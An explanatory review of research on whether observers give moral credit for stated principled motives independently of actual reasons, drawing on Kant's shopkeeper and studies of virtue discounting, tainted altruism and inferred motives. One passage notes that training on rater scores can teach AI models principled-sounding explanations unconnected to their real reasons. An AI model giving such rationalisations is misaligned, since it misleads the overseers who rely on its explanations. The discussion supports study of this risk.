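# Whether observers credit stated principled motives independently of an agent's actual reasons

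## Stated, inferred and actual motives

People tend to judge a good deed and its agent more favourably when they believe the agent acted on principle and not for gain. Moral credit is this more favourable judgement, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate goodness, character or trustworthiness on a numerical scale. The raters are observers, meaning that they judge an act they did not perform. They cannot inspect the agent's motive, so they have to rely on the act, its circumstances and, often, the agent's own account, which may be wrong. Credit might therefore depend on the reasons agents state or on their actual reasons. This old question about people now also applies to AI models, which explain their answers and receive grades for them.

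### One act, four motives

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, describes a merchant who keeps one fixed price and does not overcharge an inexperienced buyer, because his own advantage requires it. God and the Good Life's *Do Your Duty*, a teaching text from the University of Notre Dame, reproduces the passage in translation. The philosopher Velleman retells the case with two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One does so to attract more customers, while the other would rather shortchange people and refrains only because duty forbids it. Philosophers still dispute Kant's view that only the dutiful shopkeeper's act has moral worth. The case is useful to experimenters because the motive varies while the observable act stays the same.

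Suppose a psychologist writes the scene up for a survey and adds that the shopkeeper gave correct change because he thinks cheating is wrong. This motive is stipulated, meaning that the experimenter's text gives it as fact and the participant has no reason to doubt it. Outside a survey, no narrator settles what the motive was. Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2023) stipulated motives in some of the fourteen experiments in *Virtue Discounting*. One version described a woman who was especially generous when others were watching because she knew her reputation would improve.

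A stated motive is one the agent claims to have. The shopkeeper says he would never cheat anyone, and this claim may be true, a lie, or an honest mistake about himself.

If the shopkeeper says nothing, or the customer does not believe him, the customer can still infer a motive from the act and its setting. Giving correct change to a tourist who will never come back looks honest, but giving it in front of a queue of regulars could just as easily be a way to advertise the shop. In several experiments, Kraft-Todd and colleagues also told participants only that a woman had done her good deeds in public, or in private, without giving her reason. Carlson, Bigman and colleagues (2022) point out in *How inferred motives shape moral judgements* that the same intentional act can serve many different motives, so such inferences are shaky. They also depend on who is judging whom. In *People Are More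 Skeptical of Others' Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own*, Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) found that people doubted others' motives for public virtue more than their own when they judged the two separately, but not when they judged them side by side.

The operative reason is the consideration that actually produced the behaviour. It corresponds closely to what philosophers call a motivating reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes as the reason for which someone acts. A normative reason is a consideration that favours the act, whether or not it motivated anyone. In the entry's example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The good reason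 would still exist, and she could state it, but it would not be why she acted.

A less obvious case is the agent who recognises two reasons but acts on only one. The entry imagines someone who vacuums early in the morning, knowing that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Only one of these considerations may have moved the person to act. Likewise, the shopkeeper believes that cheating is wrong and knows that honest shops keep their customers. If he cites his belief about cheating, he is sincere, but he may still have been honest in order to keep his customers. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the behaviour or, for a machine, the output. It is a rationalisation if it offers a plausible reason for behaviour that something else produced. A rationalisation need not be a lie and can't be identified from its wording,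 so tests of faithfulness have to look beyond the explanation itself.

Philosophers and psychologists use "motive" and "reason" slightly differently. For Carlson and colleagues, a motive is a psychological state that directs someone towards an end they want, such as a wish for more customers. Philosophers use "reason" to mean a consideration, such as the fact that correct change brings customers back. In the shopkeeper's case the two go together, and someone who knows one can usually work out the other.

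### What "principled" covers

Kraft-Todd and colleagues asked observers how much each of six motives drove a woman's good behaviour. Three concerned her values: thinking it was the right thing to do, wanting to be generous (or impartial), and wanting to benefit others. Two concerned what she stood to gain, either a better reputation or some other personal benefit. The last was a wish to lead by example. The researchers then applied factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, to data from 4,087 participants. The three motives about values formed one group, which the researchers labelled "principled", and reputation and personal benefit formed another. Leading by example belonged about equally to both.

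Someone has a principled motive if they act because they think the act is right, because they identify with a virtue, or because they want to benefit others. The shopkeeper acts on principle if he gives correct change because he thinks shortchanging is wrong, wants to be an honest man, or can see that the customer is hard up and would miss the money. He does not act on principle if he does it to get repeat business or a reputation for honesty. "Unprincipled" here means only that the motive is not a principled one, and doesn't imply wickedness.

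This notion is wider than Kant's. For Kant, a sympathetic person who helps because they enjoy helping acts from inclination, and deserves praise and encouragement but not high esteem. Observers in these surveys did not make that distinction. If they thought a woman wanted to benefit others, they also tended to think she was doing what she believed was right. This grouping describes how observers classify motives and is not evidence of how motives are organized in the people who have them.

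### Act, character and trust

Studies of moral credit measure at least three different things, and the word "good" is often used for more than one of them. An observer can rate the act (was it right to give correct change?), the agent's character (is this a good man?) or trust in the agent (would you leave your wallet on his counter?). A motive can change one of these ratings without changing the others. Both of Velleman's shopkeepers give the customer the same coins, so an observer might call both acts right, think less of the man who did it to attract business, and still buy from him without counting the change, because his interest in repeat business is enough to guarantee that it will be correct.

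Observers can judge an act differently from the person who did it. In one case that Carlson and colleagues review, someone throws a dying man overboard to keep a full lifeboat from sinking. Observers judged the act moral but did not take it as a sign of good character. The wording of a question therefore matters. For their "moral goodness" measure, Kraft-Todd and colleagues asked participants how morally good the *actor* was, although the name suggests a judgment of the act. The answers correlated strongly (0.74) with ratings of how generous or impartial she was, as expected of two questions about the same person. Neither measure shows whether participants thought the donation or the fair division was itself a better act when the motive was better.

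Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, follow earlier researchers in defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability based on positive expectations about another person's intentions or behaviour. They distinguish trust in someone's benevolence from trust in their integrity, roughly the belief that the person means well from the belief that they are truthful. They measured trust in benevolence with the trust game, in which a player can keep a sum of money or pass it to a partner. Money passed on grows, and the partner may return some of it or keep it all. To measure trust in integrity, they devised the Rely-or-Verify game, in which a player decides whether to rely on the truth of what another person says.

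Levine and Schweitzer's experiments show that one trust score is not enough, because the same kind of lie can raise one sort of trust and lower another. In the first experiment, a "sender" saw a coin land on heads and reported the result to a "receiver", who had to guess it from the report alone. A correct guess paid the sender $2 and the receiver nothing. A wrong guess paid the sender $1.75 and the receiver $1. So a sender who lied gave up 25 cents to get the receiver a dollar. Participants then showed more trust in senders who had told this generous lie than in those who had told the selfish truth. But in later work using the Rely-or-Verify game, lies of this kind reduced trust. Similarly, a customer who learns that a shopkeeper's fine words about honesty are false might still think him kind but stop believing what he says.

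### A design that separates the statement from the reason

Generous liars and selfish truth-tellers differ in both intention and honesty, so Levine and Schweitzer ran a further experiment that varied the two independently. Intentions had a large effect on trust in the trust game, while deception itself had none. The same method would show how much moral credit depends on the stated motive and how much on the actual reason. In a hypothetical experiment, the shopkeeper always gives honest change. He says either that cheating is wrong or that honest change is good for trade, and his actual reason is either principle or trade, independently of what he says. Each observer is randomly assigned one of the four combinations, learns the actual reason, and rates the shopkeeper's character out of 100. The ratings below are invented.

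| | Operative reason principled | Operative reason unprincipled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement principled | 85 | 75 | 80 |
| Statement unprincipled | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Average | 82.5 | 67.5 | |

The average effect of the statement is the difference between the row averages, 80 − 70 = 10 points. The average effect of the operative reason is the difference between the column averages, 82.5 − 67.5 = 15 points. On these figures, observers give more weight to the shopkeeper's operative reason than to what he says, but they still give him some credit for saying it.

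Stating a principled motive raises the rating by 10 points on average, but the increase is 5 points (85 − 80) when the shopkeeper really did act on principle and 15 (75 − 60) when he acted for trade. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Part of the difference might be an artefact of the scale, since a rating of 80 has less room to rise than a rating of 60.

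If observers cared only about the actual reason, the two rows would be identical. If they punished hypocrisy, the shopkeeper who talks of principle but acts for trade would score below 60, worse than the one who admits to acting for trade. To interpret that cell, an experimenter also has to specify whether the shopkeeper is lying or has deceived himself, because observers may well forgive only one of these.

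All of this assumes that observers know the operative reason, which in ordinary life they mostly do not. The full design therefore needs to tell only half the observers what moved the shopkeeper and give the other half just the act and the statement, which makes eight groups. In a written story, the uninformed observers have no access to the operative reason, so their ratings should not differ between the two columns. With a live or filmed agent they might differ, and the difference would show how much of the real reason observers can detect from tone, hesitation or conduct. Suppose the uninformed observers give 82 after a principled statement and 66 after an unprincipled one, whatever the operative reason. The principled statement then adds 16 points when observers cannot check it, compared with 15 in the unprincipled column of the table, so it would have nearly the same effect even when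 observers know it is false. A real result like this would be strong evidence that credit follows the statement independently of the reason.

The agent in the table could also be an AI model that gives a reason for its answer. Human raters and automated judges, which are themselves AI models, read each response with any explanation it contains, and either score it or pick the better of two. Developers use these judgments to train models towards the responses that did well. If a principled-sounding explanation raises the score regardless of what produced the answer, training can teach a model to give that explanation without changing its actual reason.

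### The parts of the table that studies fill

Few experiments come close to including all eight groups. Much of the research that Carlson and colleagues review told observers the motive outright, so it measured the effect of a stipulated motive but not of a statement about one. The woman in Kraft-Todd and colleagues' stories never explains herself. Other experiments vary the statement but leave the actual motive unknown. In research summarised by Coppock (2003), Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier varied the motive a company declared for its good works and how obvious its own benefit was. Observers could suspect self-interest, but they were not told the company's actual motive. Levine and Schweitzer did fill all four cells of a two-by-two table, but they used a lie about a coin instead of a claim about a motive.

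A study in which every agent tells the truth about his motives cannot separate the effect of the stated motive from the effect of the actual one. In the invented table, such a study would compare the shopkeeper who acts on principle and says so with the one who acts for trade and says so, and the difference would be 25 points (85 − 60). That is the sum of the two average effects, 10 points for the statement and 15 for the reason.

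## How ratings change when an experiment supplies the motive

Most researchers who study motives and moral credit state the agent's motive as fact, give different participants different motives for the same deed, and compare their ratings. Motive has a large effect on ratings in these experiments, often larger than the effect of how much good the agent does. Kraft-Todd and colleagues ran the largest set, fourteen online experiments with 9,360 participants in all.

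### Public and private virtue

The experiments studied virtue discounting, the tendency to see someone as less virtuous when other people know about their good deeds. Each participant imagined knowing a woman who was either generous or impartial, and most versions listed three things she had done. The generous woman had, for example, volunteered at a homeless shelter, given money to charities and donated blood. The impartial woman had divided work evenly in a group project and made auditions blind. Participants also read whether she acted in public or in private, and then rated how generous or impartial she was from 0 to 100.

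Participants rated the public woman 72.06 on average and the private woman 82.30. Publicity lowered ratings more for generosity (71.26 in public against 84.20 in private) than for impartiality (72.99 against 80.10). In two experiments, some participants read nothing about whether other people knew. They rated the generous woman about as highly as participants who read that she acted in private, and about 6 points higher than those who read that she acted in public. So the difference seems to come from publicity lowering credit rather than privacy raising it.

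Several experiments changed the motive along with the setting, so the ten-point gap could mean that participants thought less of the public woman because of her audience or because of her motive. In the first four, the private woman was especially generous when no one was watching "since she knows that acting in this way is consistent with her values". The public woman was especially generous in front of others "since she knows that her reputation for being generous will improve". Most of the later experiments gave no motive, and two of them, the tenth and fourteenth, also combined each motive with each setting. The table shows how many participants read each combination and how the public woman's rating compared with the private woman's.

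| Motive given | Participants, private | Participants, public | Public minus private | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,312 | 2,360 | −5.60 | −7.41 to −3.78 |
| Reputational | 486 | 1,669 | −2.59 | −6.19 to 1.01 |
| Principled | 1,681 | 472 | +2.80 | −0.82 to 6.43 |

When no motive was stated, participants rated the woman who acted publicly 5.60 points lower. When the experiment supplied either motive, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Kraft-Todd and colleagues conclude that people use publicity to infer motive, and no longer need to once they know the motive.

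That conclusion is a little too strong. The interval for the reputational motive includes a discount of 5.60 points, so publicity may matter as much there as when no motive is given. Both non-significant results also depend on a strict correction for comparing many pairs of groups. Without it, the p-values would be about 0.02 for the reputational motive and 0.01 for the principled one, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Publicity may slightly lower ratings of a woman who wants a good reputation and slightly raise ratings of one who acts on principle. The test of whether the gap varies with the motive was clearly significant.

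The motive affected ratings far more than the audience did. The researchers show the average for each motive only in a chart, but they describe ratings of the reputation-seeking woman as slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Their other numbers allow an estimate of the difference between the motives. Reputational motives accompanied 37% of the public descriptions but only 11% of the private ones, and the reverse was true of principled motives. The gaps in the table account for only 2 to 4 points of the overall ten-point difference, depending on whether they are weighted by the private or the public group sizes. The other 6 to 8 points must come from the unequal mix of motives. If moving about 26% of a group from one motive to the other changes its average by 6 to 8 points, the two motives must be roughly 25 to 30 points apart. This calculation ignores the researchers' adjustments for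 differences between experiments, so the result is approximate.

The groups are so unequal because the first six experiments always paired principled motives with private acts and reputational motives with public ones. Only the tenth and fourteenth experiments include the opposite pairings, and one of these is odd because the woman does good in private for the sake of her reputation. The early descriptions also differed in more than motive. The woman who was generous in private was also generous in company, which may have made her seem more consistent. In the fifth and sixth experiments, the wording the researchers list gives no motive and describes her only as especially generous when others were watching, or even when no one was. They still count these 786 participants among those who knew her motive. Analyzing the tenth and fourteenth experiments alone would avoid most of these problems.

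### Less principle or more vanity?

In seven of the experiments, participants also rated the woman's principled motives, her self-interested motives and her wish to lead by example. Kraft-Todd and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect of publicity on participants' other ratings is explained by their beliefs about her motives.

Publicity lowered belief in a principled motive by 0.56 standardised units, and each unit of that belief went with a rating 0.55 units higher. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.31, out of a total effect of 0.36. On the researchers' more exact figures, weaker belief in principle accounts for 86.6% of the discount and stronger belief in reputation-seeking for 12.7%. Leading by example contributes −3.7%, because publicity made that motive seem more likely and participants rated the woman slightly higher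 for it. Together the three motives explain 95.6% of the effect.

Observers therefore seem to rate public virtue lower mainly because they see less principle in it, and only slightly because they see more vanity. The researchers had expected selfish motives to explain most of the difference. Beliefs about the two kinds of motive were only moderately negatively correlated (−0.46), so a participant could think that the woman wanted both to help and to be admired.

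In their discussion, the researchers give different shares: 72.3% for principle, 9.3% for reputation and −7.3% for leading by example. They put the total at 72.6%, but the three shares add up to 74.3%. The figures in the results section match the published coefficients, so they are safer to use. Principle has by far the largest share in both versions.

Neither version proves that beliefs about motive caused the ratings. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting and in random order, and "How generous is she?" is very close to "Does she want to be generous?". Someone who had already decided that the woman was generous would probably give high answers to both. Supplying the motive gives better evidence, because experimenters randomly assign the motive each participant reads.

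Beliefs about motive can also change without any change in moral goodness ratings. Law and colleagues, for example, found greater doubt about other people's public motives. In their third experiment, this doubt came with lower ratings of trustworthiness but not of moral goodness.

### Motive against the amount of good

*Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* (Erlandsson, Wingren and Andersson, 2020) compared how the amount of help and the helper's motive affect the credit a helper receives. In the largest study, 459 Americans read about ten helpers. The descriptions varied in how much the helper gave and in one other feature, such as the motive. Participants rated their first impression of each helper and how sympathetic and moral the helper seemed. The researchers averaged the three ratings on a scale from −2 to +5.

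Participants rated a man who volunteered at a soup kitchen for either 2 or 10 hours a week, either to contribute to his community or because a girl he liked worked there. His average rating was 3.53 with the community motive and 1.99 with the romantic one. Volunteering 10 hours instead of 2 raised his rating only from 2.53 to 3.01. Partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after removing what the other factors explain, was 0.27 for motive and 0.04 for hours. The man was rated higher when he gave 2 hours for his community (3.36) than when he gave 10 hours to be near the girl (2.31).

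Another helper made a monthly donation either out of empathy for people in need or to avoid feeling distressed herself. Participants rated her 3.19 when she acted out of empathy and 1.94 when she wanted to avoid distress, with a partial eta squared of 0.17. Her rating was almost the same whether she gave $30 (2.69) or $6 (2.44). Participants preferred a feeling directed at other people to a wish for her own relief, and were not simply rewarding emotion, since she acted on a feeling in both versions.

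Erlandsson and colleagues also described a donor who either hung a thank-you letter outside her office door or put it in a drawer. Neither version stated why she did it. Participants at a Swedish university rated the donor who hid the letter higher (1.83 against 1.31, on a scale from −4 to +4), while American participants rated the two donors almost equally (2.86 for hiding it and 2.90 for displaying it). Publicity alone had a less consistent effect than an explicit motive, as one would expect if observers have to guess the donor's reasons.

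The design somewhat favored motive over amount of help, because each participant saw only one version of each helper. Few people know whether 2 hours a week is a lot of volunteering, but a romantic motive is easy to judge without a comparison. Law and colleagues cite earlier work by Hsee showing that people who judge one option at a time rely more on features that are easy to evaluate. Had participants compared the 2-hour and 10-hour volunteers side by side, the hours might have counted for more. A milder selfish motive or a hundredfold difference in help could also have changed the result.

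Furr, Prentice and colleagues (2024), in *Is Doing Good Good Enough?*, used 150 scenarios in four studies with more than 1,200 participants, which makes it less likely that the result comes from one odd story. They propose that moral praise depends on what the person did, why they did it, whether they sacrificed something, and whether they felt tempted to avoid the sacrifice. All four affected participants' impressions, but the purity of the motive had the strongest effect. It also mattered whether the person had made the motive their own or was responding to outside pressure.

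Participants generally preferred people who did the right thing automatically to people who had to deliberate and make an effort. The shopkeeper who would rather shortchange his customers and refrains only out of duty has a principled motive, but observers might still think less of him than of someone who was never tempted.

In *The Influence of Motive and Outcome on Age-Related Differences in Prosocial Evaluation*, Lin and Fung (2025) varied both the motive for an act and its outcome. They ran two preregistered studies, recording their plans before collecting data, with 949 participants in all. The younger groups averaged about 30 years old and the older groups about 60. Both rated acts with an emotional motive, or a wish to benefit someone else, as more prosocial even when they turned out badly than acts done for material or social gain that turned out well.

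An emotional benefit is still a benefit to the agent, so these participants did not object to every kind of self-interest. They may have seen the agent's pleasure in helping as a sign that the agent cared. The measure also makes an effect of motive somewhat more likely, because "prosocial" can describe the intention behind an act as well as its effects. Participants could call a failed attempt to help prosocial without thinking it did any good.

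Lin and Fung found that age made little difference unless participants knew the agent's age and the outcome was bad. In that case, older participants were more lenient towards older agents than towards younger ones if the motive was social, but less lenient if it was material. So credit can depend on who is acting even when observers know the motive.

### When the same selfish motive costs more

The studies of helpers compare a good motive with a worse one, but Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, kept the selfish motive fixed and changed the act. In their first experiment, a man volunteered several hours a week at a woman's workplace to win her affection, and did a good job. Some participants read that she worked at a homeless shelter and others that she worked at a coffee shop. They rated him as less moral when he helped at the shelter (4.75 out of 9) than when he helped at the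 coffee shop (5.62).

A third group read both stories, and the difference almost disappeared (5.11 for the shelter and 5.33 for the coffee shop). These participants also recognised that his work at the shelter was more beneficial, unlike those who read only one story. People therefore do not seem to accept the lower moral rating for charity as a principle when they can see what it implies.

In another experiment, participants read about Mulberry, a department store owner who wanted to improve his company's reputation and attract customers. He either gave several million dollars to charity or spent it on advertising. The researchers also reminded some participants that he could have chosen the other option, and told them whether charity would then have received the money. *The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment in a preregistered study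 with 501 Americans, recruited to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. In both studies, participants answered questions such as how ethical Mulberry was and how much they liked him on a scale from 1 to 9, and the researchers averaged the answers.

| What participants read | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 5.70 | 5.28 |
| Bought advertising | 6.34 | 6.76 |
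| Gave to charity, with reminder | 6.53 | 6.56 |
| Bought advertising, with reminder | 5.49 | 5.58 |

The original difference between charity and advertising was only borderline significant (p = 0.052). It was much larger in the replication, with a standardised effect size of 0.84, and the reminder reversed it in both studies. Newman and Cain argue that observers give the same motive less credit when the act makes them think of a higher standard. In their account, a self-interested donation makes people think of a selfless one, so the donor falls short, but advertising does not make them think of charity unless someone mentions it.

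Alcala and colleagues also suggest that observers find the donor sneaky because a donation looks selfless. Without the reminder, participants rated Mulberry's deceptiveness at 5.06 if he gave to charity and 3.36 if he advertised. The reminder reduced the donor's score to 4.34. It reversed which man participants preferred, but they still rated the donor as more deceptive. Suspicion of deceit can therefore be only part of the explanation. It still matters for a study of stated motives, because it suggests that a gift can look like a false claim to generosity even if the donor says nothing.

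The bias can also cost charities money. Newman and Cain describe Daniel Pallotta, whose for-profit company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years. After the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, criticism ruined the company, and by his account donations from one annual event fell from $71 million to $11 million. The researchers asked participants to choose between a similar promoter, who took 5% of what he raised, and a rival who charged a flat $10,000 but usually raised less. Participants who imagined running a charity gave up an average of $173,470 in extra funds to avoid the profit-making promoter, compared with $59,090 for those who imagined raising money for a corporation.

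In the replication, participants again rated this promoter as less moral when he worked for a charity (5.16 against 5.74). Following the original rules, Alcala and colleagues excluded 149 of the 501 participants for failing a comprehension check or choosing inconsistently. The difference remained when everyone was included (5.40 against 5.92).

A company's motive is often less explicit than Mulberry's. In their last experiment, Newman and Cain used a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap pledged half the profits from certain products to fight disease. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain*, participants rated the company poorly when reminded that it kept the other half. They rated it more highly when they also considered that it could have donated nothing. Participants were not told that Gap was giving to make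 money, so the profit alone was enough to affect its ratings.

### Credit for a motive is not credit for a claim

When a narrator states the agent's motive as fact, ratings measure how much credit participants give the agent for that motive. If the generous woman herself had said that she was acting on her values, participants might have believed her, ignored her, or thought worse of her for saying it.

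Trenfield, Szanton and colleagues (2026), in *Charity or Solidarity?*, tested how much a narrator's confirmation of a motive affects ratings. In their seventh study, 393 participants evaluated two men, one who donated out of generosity and one out of a sense of justice. Some read a narrator's description of each donation and its motive. Others saw posts on a charity's website in which the donors stated the same motives in nearly the same words. Moral approval, which combined ratings of the donor's morality, genuineness and motive, averaged 4.11 out of 5 when the narrator stated the motive and 3.7 when the donors did.

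When the narrator stated the donor's motive, participants gave the generous donor and the one who cared about justice the same approval rating, 4.1. When the donors stated these principled motives themselves, approval fell to 3.5 for the one who claimed to be generous and 3.8 for the one who claimed to care about justice. Participants were also more suspicious that the donor who claimed to be generous was trying to improve his reputation.

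Results from stories that stipulate a motive will therefore tend to overstate the credit an agent can earn by announcing the same motive. It is uncertain how much of the loss comes from announcing the motive, because the men on the website also publicised their donations. Trenfield and colleagues did not include a donor who posted about his gift without explaining it, and they point out that a donor who states a virtuous motive might even earn more credit than one who posts without explanation.

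## How observers infer a motive they are not told

Observers usually aren't told why someone did a good deed, so they have to infer the motive. A customer who sees a shopkeeper count out the correct change might think of several explanations, such as honesty, a wish to keep customers or fear of getting caught. The customer then looks for cues that make some explanations more likely than others, such as who was watching, what the shopkeeper stood to gain, whether he hesitated and how he has treated people before. The customer then settles on a motive, or a mixture of motives, and thinks better or worse of the shopkeeper. All this can take a moment and little conscious thought, and observers may start guessing what the agent is thinking before he has done anything.

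### Discounting and suspicion

Kelley (1973), in *The processes of causal attribution*, described a discounting principle, by which people give less weight to one possible cause when they can see other plausible causes. By this principle, correct change is weaker evidence of a shopkeeper's honesty when he is in front of a queue of regulars, whose business he wants to keep, than when he is alone with a tourist.

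Invented figures can show how much an audience weakens the evidence that a good deed was principled. Suppose an observer believes that 50 in every 100 shopkeepers are honest on principle and always give correct change. The other 50 give correct change 20% of the time when they are alone with a tourist and 80% of the time in front of regulars. Of the 60 shopkeepers who give correct change to a lone tourist, 50 are principled, or 83%. In front of regulars, it is 50 out of 90, or 56%. The shopkeepers are equally principled in both cases, but the regulars give the others a reason to behave well. Virtue discounting, the lower rating of good deeds done in public, fits this reasoning.

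The observer's conclusion also depends on their prior beliefs. A cynic who thinks that only 20 shopkeepers in 100 are principled would put the chance that this one is principled at 56% after seeing correct change given to the lone tourist, and at 24% after seeing it given in front of the queue. Even the second figure is slightly above 20%, so discounting reduces the credit for a good deed without making the deed a reason to think worse of the agent.

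People often discount personal motives too little when the situation could also explain the behaviour. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, describe a tendency to infer someone's lasting character from behaviour that the situation can fully explain. For example, a customer might decide that a waiter is a warm person even though the restaurant requires its waiters to smile.

The psychologist Steven Fein and his colleagues found that suspicion makes people less prone to treat behaviour as a sign of character when something else could explain it. In two experiments, participants who learned that a man was following instructions still drew conclusions about his character from what he did. Participants who had reason to suspect that he wanted to ingratiate himself or to avoid a job he did not want were more cautious. Both groups knew of another explanation, but a possible hidden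 motive affected their judgement more than an instruction did.

Fein also found that suspicious observers think harder about possible causes and draw firm conclusions about a person once further information makes the alternatives less plausible. A customer who suspects the shopkeeper of acting to impress the queue can therefore change her mind when she sees him treat a lone tourist the same way. But suspicion sometimes lowered people's opinion of a man even when they were not convinced that an ulterior motive had affected his behaviour, which discounting alone would not do. This was especially likely if they thought his actions or motives could affect them.

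### Thoughts that match the act

Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Moral character evaluation*, studied what observers assume an agent is thinking as he faces a decision. They ran eight studies using four dilemmas. In one, a hospital director could spend $3 million to save a five-year-old or to make improvements that would save more lives later. In another, a man hiding from Nazi soldiers could smother a crying baby or let the noise give everyone away. In the third, a military commander had to decide whether to bomb an inn where terrorists were meeting but innocent people were also inside. The fourth was about which of two patients should have surgery first.

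Each of the first four studies used one dilemma and had between 95 and 146 participants. Participants rated how strongly the agent was probably experiencing two moral thoughts, one in favour of each option. In Johnny's case, one thought was that it is wrong to let a child die and the other was that the money could save many more lives. The researchers then told participants which option the agent had chosen, varying this at random, and participants rated his character.

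The researchers compared three accounts of how these thoughts might affect credit. According to the direct-information account, any moral thought reflects well on the agent, whatever he does next. According to the matching-praise account, observers credit him for a moral thought only if he acts in line with it. According to the competing-blame account, observers think worse of him if he has a moral thought and then does the opposite.

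| | Thought favouring the chosen act | Thought favouring the other act |
|---|---|---|
| Direct information predicts | More credit | More credit |
| Matching praise predicts | More credit | No effect |
| Competing blame predicts | No prediction | Less credit |
| Standardised effects in the four studies | 0.20 to 0.37, all significant | −0.14 to 0.16, none significant |

The results fitted only matching praise, in which observers credit an agent for the thought that supports his choice and don't blame him for the competing one. When the director let Johnny die, participants who thought he had the other lives in mind gave him more credit. How strongly they thought he also felt it was wrong to let a child die made no reliable difference. These studies cannot rule out a little blame, because the samples were small and three of the four estimates for the competing thought were slightly below zero.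 Two larger studies, with 464 and 963 participants, are more convincing because in both, only the matching thought predicted credit.

In the study with 963 participants, two commanders watched the inn from different places. Both knew who was inside, but through the window one could see only a wanted terrorist and the other only the innkeeper's family. Participants assumed that what each man saw would influence what he was thinking. They rated the commander who bombed the inn 4.91 if he could see the terrorist and 4.66 if he could see the family. The order reversed for the commander who held fire, whom they rated 6.33 if he could see the terrorist and 6.45 if he could see the family. These differences are small, and the decision to bomb or hold fire affected the ratings far more. But a similar pattern appeared in a follow-up in which the researchers did not ask about thoughts, so people seem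 to make these inferences without prompting.

Participants never learned whether either thought had caused the decision. An agent cannot act on a reason that never occurred to him, but Critcher and colleagues point out that a thought can be active in someone's mind without producing the act. Observers gave credit when a good reason was probably present and supported the act, which was the closest they could get to identifying the reason behind it. Someone who has a good reason in mind but acts on another might therefore receive credit for the good one. A stated reason could earn credit in the same way, by persuading observers that the agent had it in mind.

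This result may not hold when one of the motives is selfish, because both thoughts in each dilemma were moral. If the director had also stood to receive a bonus for saving money, observers might have given him much less credit for thinking of the other lives.

### The speed of a decision

Hesitation can suggest that the agent felt a strong pull the other way. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, asked 119 people to judge two men, Justin and Nate, who had each found a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decided quickly, and Nate only after long deliberation. Some participants read that both men handed in the wallets, and others that both kept the money. Participants thought better of Justin than of Nate when the men handed in the wallets, and worse of him when they kept the money. They also thought Justin had been much more certain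 (6.17 out of 7, against 2.33 for Nate), and this difference in perceived certainty statistically accounted for the difference in character ratings.

In a second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a struggling mother whose wealthy employer offered to triple her salary if she let him adopt her son. She was already suspicious of his interest in the boy. She took either three seconds or three days to accept or refuse. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much she wanted to protect her children and how much she wanted money, and the researchers subtracted the money rating from the protection rating.

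| Pamela's decision | After three seconds | After three days |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the offer | 3.89 | 2.78 |
| Accepted the offer | −3.32 | −1.68 |

A quick decision made the winning motive, good or bad, look stronger. The researchers compare the decision to a tug-of-war, which lasts longer when the two sides are evenly matched. In their analysis, participants took speed as a sign of certainty and certainty as a sign of a one-sided motive, which affected how they judged Pamela's character.

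The evidence that a decision's speed affects moral judgements is stronger for bad decisions than for good ones. Participants clearly condemned Pamela more when she accepted quickly, but the extra credit for refusing quickly was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Speed may have had a larger effect on judgements of the men with the wallets because each participant compared a quick man with a slow one.

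Observers draw different inferences from speed when the agent has no control over it. Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum gave 256 students a version of Johnny's case with two directors, one of whom had hours to think while the other had to decide at once. A separate group expected the hurried director to feel that letting the child die was wrong, but thought he was less likely to realise that the money could save more lives. The students rated the hurried director 6.07 if he saved Johnny and 5.14 if he let him die. For the director with time to think, the ratings were closer together (5.61 and 5.22). Haste made the ratings depend more on the director's choice because it changed which reasons he could plausibly have had in mind. It did not raise or lower ratings overall.

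### Rewards that might not come

A possible reward gives observers an obvious reason to doubt a good motive, but they also consider how likely the reward was. Silver and Silverman (2022), in *Doing good for (maybe) nothing*, told 150 participants about a coffee chain that switched to fair-trade beans. The chain expected either a certain profit of $1 million from the change or a 10% chance of $10 million and otherwise nothing, which are worth the same on average. Participants rated the purity of the chain's motives 4.40 out of 7 when the profit was uncertain and 3.12 when it was certain.

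Silver and Silverman suggest that observers ask whether the agent would have done the good deed without a reward, which is easier to imagine if the agent acted knowing there might be none. To test this, they had 605 participants read about a plastics company launching a recyclable bottle. When the company had a 10% chance of making $1 million, participants rated its motives 4.14 if it made the money and 4.41 if it made nothing. When a profit of $100,000 was certain from the start, they rated its motives 3.04. The company's prospects at the time of the decision affected the ratings much more than what it eventually earned.

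The agent's circumstances can reverse the effect. In one study, 1,007 participants read about a student who volunteered at a charity event in return for either a $20 gift card or a raffle ticket with a 5% chance of winning $400. The student's motives seemed purer with the raffle ticket (4.20 against 3.68). But if participants also read that the student was $400 short on rent, the motives seemed less pure with the ticket than with the gift card (2.72 against 3.07). The prize was the amount the student needed, so it was harder to imagine the student volunteering without a reward.

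Observers may be too generous when they credit a company with purer motives because its profit was uncertain. A company that cares only about profit could be just as willing to take a 10% chance of $10 million as a certain $1 million, provided it can bear the risk. In another study, the uncertain profit was worth five times as much on average as the certain one, and participants read that the company would not lose money either way, so a company that cared only about profit would have had good reason to go ahead. Participants still rated the company's motives as purer when the profit was uncertain (4.44 against 3.35).

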